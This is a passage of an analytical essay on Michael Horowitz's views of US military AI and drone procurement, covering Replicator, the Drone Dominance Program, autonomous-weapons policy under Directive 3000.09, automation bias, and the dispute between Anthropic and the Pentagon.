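The program continued under other names. The Washington Times (2025) reported a Pentagon statement that the whole portfolio had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. Replicator's second phase, which bought defenses against small drones, had already gone to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it. The Congressional Research Service still lists as open questions whether the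 chosen systems can fly far enough for a Pacific war and cope with the weather there.

Supporters argue that Replicator mattered more for changing how the Pentagon buys weapons than for the drones it delivered. This claim is hard to test because the war in Ukraine was also pushing the Pentagon toward the same changes.

### Horowitz's diagnosis

Horowitz blames the budget system first. Even in a good year, he told Schneider, a service waits two years between deciding to invest in a technology and getting the money. When Congress fails to pass a budget, it extends the old one, and the Pentagon generally cannot start new programs. Inside the Pentagon, "fourteen different people can say no and stop a capability", but no single person can approve it.

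He also explains that the Pentagon could not just buy more of its best missiles, because the factories that make high-end munitions such as the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile have limited capacity and take years to expand even with full funding. In his view, this left attritable systems as the only weapons the United States could add in quantity in the short term.

The analyst Bill Greenwalt warned a House hearing in October 2023, less than two months after Replicator was announced, that the Pentagon's acquisition system could not meet the program's timetable except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules. Two later programs are a better test of Horowitz's diagnosis, because one moved fast and the other was funded from the start.

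### LUCAS and drone dominance

The program that moved quickly was LUCAS, the Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, a long-range one-way attack drone that the United States copied from the Shahed-136. Horowitz and Kahn report that it went through the acquisition system in eighteen months, joined American forces in the Middle East in December 2025 and first saw combat in the opening wave of attacks on Iran. Starting from a design that Russia and Iran had proved in war probably saved a lot of time.

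Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands those forces, has called LUCAS indispensable, though his endorsement doesn't establish how many targets it has hit. In March 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that American production capacity for it was unclear. By May, Horowitz was calling LUCAS the American military's first precise mass system. That is awkward for someone who helped drive Replicator, since it implies that the hundreds of drones delivered earlier did not amount to mass.

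The Drone Dominance Program, which the Pentagon started in 2025, buys small one-way attack drones for combat units. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 drones over two years, with companies competing in four rounds called gauntlets. Orders would grow each round, while the price per drone fell from $5,000 to $2,300. The goal has since become less clear. Owen West, who now directs the Defense Innovation Unit, told senators early in 2026 that the Pentagon intended to buy more than 200,000 drones by January 2028.

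A British company, Skycutter, came first in the opening round with a drone it had developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall. According to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), Skycutter says SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month. At that rate, SkyFall could have filled the American order of 22,320 in under six days. But American law bars the military from using Chinese components, so the two companies had to redesign the drone without them.

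The eleven winners were supposed to deliver half of their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. In June the Pentagon reported that it had accepted a first batch and that nearly 2,000 more drones had shipped. By August 25, more than five months after the competition, companies had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 percent of the total, though some were still awaiting inspection. Only three of the eleven companies had finished. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China. Officials knew about the shortage and placed large orders partly to encourage companies to make the parts, so some delay was to be expected.

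The drones' performance is improving faster than the pace of deliveries. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that all eleven models that flew the long-distance test in the second round reached 15 kilometers, while only 24 percent had reached 10 kilometers in the first. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the second round's winners. One of them, Perennial Autonomy, led the long-range category, although in late August the program's tracker listed none of its first-round order as delivered. The company had taken over that order from another company and had supplied many drones to American units under other contracts. Two more full rounds should follow, about six months apart.

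This record complicates Horowitz's diagnosis. Drone dominance had funding and strong political support, but it still fell behind because the factories that make the parts could not keep up. Horowitz and Kahn argued in March that the United States could scale up a drone like LUCAS within months if it invested enough. They pointed to how quickly Russia had done so, but Russia can buy Chinese parts. Shashank Joshi had raised this problem in the interview with Schneider, and Horowitz agreed but said he was probably more optimistic about building at low cost. Cheap weapons may be easier to scale up than exquisite ones, but the United States first has to build much of the supply chain.

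### How much the Pentagon spends

Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that the United States spends less than 0.5 percent of its defense budget on fielding precise mass. They do not explain how they calculated this, and it is hard to reconcile with another of Horowitz's figures. Hicks and Sherman quote an analysis in which he and colleagues found that the July 2025 spending law put at least $7.7 billion into developing and scaling such systems. If the Pentagon spent that in one year, it would be almost 0.8 percent of a $1 trillion defense budget, before counting anything in the regular budget. Spread over two years, it would be about 0.4 percent a year.

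The claim can be true if "fielding" excludes development and the money is spent slowly. The same law included $2.1 billion for autonomous ships, for example, and in May 2026 Horowitz was still urging the Navy to start buying them. The share is small either way, but the exact threshold depends on what one counts.

### A cheaper fleet

Those ships are the center of the plan in Horowitz's *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026). The Navy had 291 ships in May 2026 but says it needs 381, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to have 283 in 2027. The big shipyards cannot close the gap soon. Most are full for several years, and they build only 1.2 Virginia-class attack submarines a year when the Navy needs two. But the United States also has 86 smaller active shipyards and eight that can build very large yachts.

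Horowitz wants these yards to build what he calls medium autonomous warships, which sail without a crew and carry missiles or sensors. His model is the *Defiant*, a 180-foot test vessel from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It costs about $25 million without weapons or mission equipment, and a ship of its size could carry eight missiles. A larger version, the *Dauntless*, could carry 16. In battle, the vessels would get targeting information from a cruiser or another large warship and otherwise operate mostly on their own.

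The $2.1 billion that Congress has provided would buy at most 84 bare *Defiants* at $25 million each, with room for 672 missiles in total. Horowitz also wants the Navy to count such vessels as ships. Adding 84 of them would then raise the fleet from 291 to 375 without putting any more sailors at sea. He insists that this is not an accounting trick, since the vessels could fire missiles and carry out surveillance. But a fleet total that counts a yacht-sized boat and an aircraft carrier as one ship each is a poor measure of strength.

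The second part of the plan supports the Hellscape concept for defending Taiwan. Horowitz proposes buying small explosive boats like those Ukraine uses in the Black Sea. Companies that make recreational boats could build them, and he thinks the boats could improve the Navy's chances in the Taiwan Strait before 2027.

The third part is cheap cruise missiles, which the Navy needs because the war with Iran used up several years' worth of Tomahawks. The Navy plans to buy about 4,500 by 2031 for $1.6 billion, or about $356,000 each. In its 2027 budget, the Navy requests 353 for $156 million, or about $442,000 each. If those are the first of the 4,500, the rest must average about $348,000, 21 percent less than the first batch. If the price doesn't fall, $1.6 billion will buy only about 3,600. Prices often fall as production grows, but Horowitz warns that earlier programs ran into delays and performance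 problems.

### Objections to the Navy plan

Some critics would say that an uncrewed ship does not deter anyone, because an enemy can sink it without killing Americans and allies may not see it as a real commitment. Horowitz replies that the Navy already has too few working ships to keep up its presence abroad, and that a ship which would not survive a war with China adds little deterrence however many people are aboard. He rejects using sailors as a tripwire. These are good arguments for buying ships that can fight, but his further claim that more American-flagged ships in more places will increase deterrence by itself is weaker, because it assumes rivals will treat an attack on an uncrewed ship much like an attack on a crewed one.

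The Navy also had an earlier program for a large uncrewed ship, whose first vessel was going to cost $500 million. Horowitz blames this mainly on the decision to leave room for an optional crew, with beds, kitchens and air conditioning, and he would drop that requirement. The crew requirement explains much of the cost, but not the Navy's own preferences. Hicks and Sherman recall that the Navy spent years on a carrier drone for surveillance and strike and ended up with a refueling tanker, though they allow that this may have been the wisest choice. Horowitz calls the Navy's attachment to large ships the main barrier to his plan, as one would expect from adoption-capacity theory.

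Reliability is the hardest problem. Horowitz concedes that the Navy's earlier uncrewed vessels, Sea Hunter and the Ghost Fleet Overlord ships, leave doubts about whether such ships can work through jamming, cyberattacks and the loss of GPS. But he argues that autonomy has improved over the past decade and that the Navy can start in safer waters and move to more dangerous ones as the ships prove reliable. That would take time, and Xi Jinping has told China's military to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027. Until the larger ships are shown to be reliable, the plan depends on small attack boats and cheap missiles, and the Navy has asked for only 353 of the missiles in 2027.

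## What Horowitz thinks AI changes in war

AI already helps guide cheap weapons over the last stretch of their flight. The pilot of an FPV drone steers it by radio, and a jammer near the target can drown out the signal just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone in until onboard software recognizes the target in the camera image. The software then steers the drone, even if the radio link fails.

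In an early 2025 conversation with Horowitz and Schneider, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, said that elite Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets up to 70 to 75 percent of the time, while average pilots managed perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With terminal guidance, the rate rose above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. The guidance software could take over for the last few hundred meters, and in some cases the last two kilometers, which is beyond the range of a local jammer.

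An army uses an average of five drones per hit at a 20 percent hit rate and 1.25 at 80 percent. A guided drone can therefore cost up to four times as much as an unguided one without costing more per hit, which leaves $1,500 for the guidance on a $500 drone. Joshi got the 80 percent figure from the companies and groups building these systems, so it may be too high. The software adds little for elite pilots and helps most when an army has to replace its trained pilots quickly.

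Joshi also asked what had happened to the drone swarms people had predicted. Horowitz answered that jamming may make them undesirable, because drones that coordinate by radio give the enemy another signal to jam or hack. He suggested that one person might instead oversee 50 weapons, each steering itself over the last two kilometers without communicating with the others.

Drones that choose targets without coordinating can waste shots on the same one. If 50 drones each picked one of 50 tanks at random and never missed, they would hit only about 32 different tanks, while a swarm that divided up the targets would hit all 50. An operator can avoid much of this waste by assigning targets before launch, and the rest is easier to accept when the drones are cheap.

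### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

If a pilot chooses a tank and the software only follows it, the drone works much like a homing missile. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, in March 2026, Horowitz described to Schneider a more independent weapon that flies to an area, checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank, and attacks. This is an autonomous weapon system, which the Pentagon defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

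The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It dates from 2012. Horowitz's office rewrote it in 2023, and he told reporters then that the new version was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons twice, in addition to the usual tests, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. Non-lethal systems and those that defend ships and bases are exempt from these reviews.

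Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that many people misread the directive. It does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon or require a "human in the loop", a phrase his office left out on purpose. It also does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments, because the first extra review comes after them. Horowitz thinks these misreadings slow the military down because people fear rules that do not exist.

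There is good evidence of this confusion. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a human in each decision to engage. Rewriting the policy did not end the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

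The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force. Horowitz takes this to mean that an informed person decides to use force and answers for it, even if nobody approves each shot. The Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that has protected ships since 1980, is his simplest example. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles are coming in.

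He then imagines a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch, with no way to call it back. The human judgment lies in the commander's authorization and the pilot's decision to fire, as it does with today's radar-guided missiles. In a harder case, a commander sends an uncrewed aircraft to shoot down enemy bombers, and the aircraft finds and attacks them itself. An autonomous tank would be a harder case still because it would meet so many different situations and targets. Horowitz expects it to need close supervision and narrow missions unless AI improves substantially.

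Across these cases, the human decision comes earlier and becomes more general. The Phalanx operator knows that missiles are approaching the ship, while the commander of the uncrewed aircraft approves a type of target without knowing exactly what it will encounter. A standard flexible enough to cover both is hard for a weapon to fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Outsiders also can't easily check how strictly the Pentagon applies it. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

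The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on September 3, and there was no public sign of a new version by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned of the risks of a rapid rewrite, and in Gallego (2026) he asked what would protect troops and allies if the Pentagon shortened testing. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

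### The case for a legal minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must react at once would be exempt.

The group's best argument is that software trained on data would fail in less predictable ways than software that follows fixed rules. The Phalanx and the Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can trace why they failed. A trained model can give wrong results with high confidence when conditions differ from its training, and nothing warns the operator. Project Maven's image recognition, for example, was trained on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added Ukrainian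 images. This weakens Horowitz's comparison between an AI-guided missile and existing ones, in which he writes that the new missile's seeker is just smarter.

The case for five seconds is weaker. The number comes partly from research on drivers in automated cars, who need about three seconds to form even a minimal grasp of a situation and keep improving until about seven. But the group's main military example is a Patriot battery that shot down an allied Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds, and the group argues that at such speeds it matters little whether control is manual or automatic. Five seconds might not have prevented that mistake, and the Patriot would probably be exempt anyway. If jamming has cut the radio link, nobody can use the five seconds, so the rule would in effect forbid weapons that choose targets after losing contact, unless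 a commander waived it.

Another way to distinguish these weapons is by target. Jones (2020), in *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that requiring human control would not affect missile defenses, because they do not target people. On this view, the Phalanx's long record provides little evidence about weapons that target soldiers. The distinction is not clear-cut, though, since the Phalanx and the Patriot can also fire at aircraft with people in them.

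Horowitz responds to calls for stricter control by saying that the law already makes humans responsible for every use of force, whether with a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. He told Schneider that if the Pentagon ignores the law, that is a reason not to do business with it at all, and has little to do with autonomy.

After the Tornado incident, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status without knowing or remembering that this would start an automatic engagement, and the battery shot down another friendly aircraft. Horowitz's own standard for human judgment requires an informed decision, which the director did not make, and holding the director accountable afterward could not undo that failure.

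He has since moved closer to those who want legislation. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (June 2026), where he and Nguyen assessed the memo separately, Horowitz wrote that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He questioned whether anyone trusted this White House to do so. He also told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that defines the human role in decisions about force.

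A section of the 2026 defense act covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Senate's next defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military plans attacks with AI. The bill doesn't define those levels, so it would write the directive's vague standard into law without clarifying it.

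### Why senior leaders worry him more

Horowitz worries more about senior leaders trusting software too much than about a rogue drone swarm. Militaries test their weapons, and the troops who use them have good reason to want them to work. He sees fewer safeguards around decision-support systems, which gather information for commanders and may recommend actions. His example is the Maven Smart System, which combines classified and public information about enemy forces and may offer increasingly specific courses of action. Leaders who rely on such a system do not necessarily have the same procedures, training and incentives as troops in the field.

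The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to trust it too much, and the bias leveled off among people who knew the most. The answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

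This gives some support to Horowitz's fear, and suggests that a leader who knows a little about AI may be at more risk than one who knows nothing. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and generals have staffs who can challenge a recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn also could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so participants who knew more may have differed in other ways.

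In the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labeled as a military site. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The strike may be a real example of what Horowitz warned about, but old data can mislead people without AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

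Directive 3000.09 does little about this risk because it governs weapons, not the software that helps commanders plan attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive's reviews could cover some of the tools Horowitz worries about most.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

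In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its contract's bans on using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

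Horowitz told Schneider in March that Anthropic's position was reasonable and the fight unnecessary. He thought large language models were not ready for autonomous weapons, and as far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking to use them that way. He said it was hard to work out how to test them for this use, and he doubted they would pass the Pentagon's own reviews. He added that a model that runs only in remote data centers could not power an autonomous weapon, because the weapon has to work without a connection. He faulted Anthropic for the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which he said nobody could define. Tan (2026) later pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the problem goes beyond one company.

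Language models still need tests that show how often they fail, even though they have improved a great deal since March. In June the White House gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, which suggests that no agreed tests existed when Horowitz raised the problem.

His view that the fight was needless is less convincing, because the two sides also disagreed about who controls an AI system once the military is using it. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, makes this point in the piece with Horowitz. The president's memorandum favors the government. Under it, no company may have the ability to disable or substantially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for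 up to a year.

Courts have split over Anthropic's supply-chain designation. In August a federal court in California found one version unconstitutional, as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld another version, under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

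### Adoption and artificial general intelligence

Horowitz regards AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a stealth bomber. Such a technology strengthens a military directly, through new uses, and indirectly, by making the economy richer. He told Schneider in early 2025 that a company's breakthrough doesn't help a military until the military adopts it. This reasoning, which underlies his adoption-capacity theory, led him to worry that American companies would invent the best AI but China's military would adopt it faster.

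That August the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which had ranked equally with its main technology offices, into the research and engineering department. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the move would add bureaucracy and signal to the military that AI was still a research project. Radha Plumb used to run the office, so she was defending her own institution. She and Horowitz pointed to a command-and-control program the office led, which produced a first usable version in eighteen months and reached commands around the world six months later.

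Their fear looks overstated so far. Within seven months, American forces were reportedly using Claude in Maven during the war with Iran. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and officials set near-term deadlines for it two months after that (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Nobody can tell whether adoption would have been faster under the old structure, and heavy use in one war does not mean that the whole military has changed how it works.

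Horowitz also rejected the idea that China might attack the United States to stop it from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. An attacker would have to believe that AGI arrives at a definite point and brings a sudden jump in power, that reaching it second is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. Horowitz doubted all of this. He added that countries very rarely start wars out of the blue, least of all against a nuclear power that can strike back.

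AI has advanced quickly since that interview without a single AGI moment, which fits the first of his doubts. But even without such a moment, a small lead could grow if AI speeds up the research behind the next generation of models. A rival would then have less reason to assume it can catch up later.

So far, though, fast followers have not fallen hopelessly behind. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. AI companies also keep much of their research secret, so a rival without good spies would struggle to know when to strike. The risk of nuclear retaliation, which is probably Horowitz's strongest argument, does not depend on AI progress.

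### Adoption without international rules

In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn warned that militaries were adopting AI faster than governments could agree on how to use it. A summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, had just ended with 35 countries endorsing its final document, down from about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the documents are not binding and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as following the laws of war.

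United Nations talks are also slow, and the countries involved want different things. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The United States has long opposed that phrase, which Horowitz says would require more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

Horowitz and Kahn fear that diplomats will write rules that do not fit the weapons, while armies field AI under patchy policies and learn little from one another. They want middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, which started and hosted the summits, to continue them with or without Washington and Beijing. That could help smaller militaries test and use AI more safely, but it would do much less to restrain the United States and China, which lead in AI.
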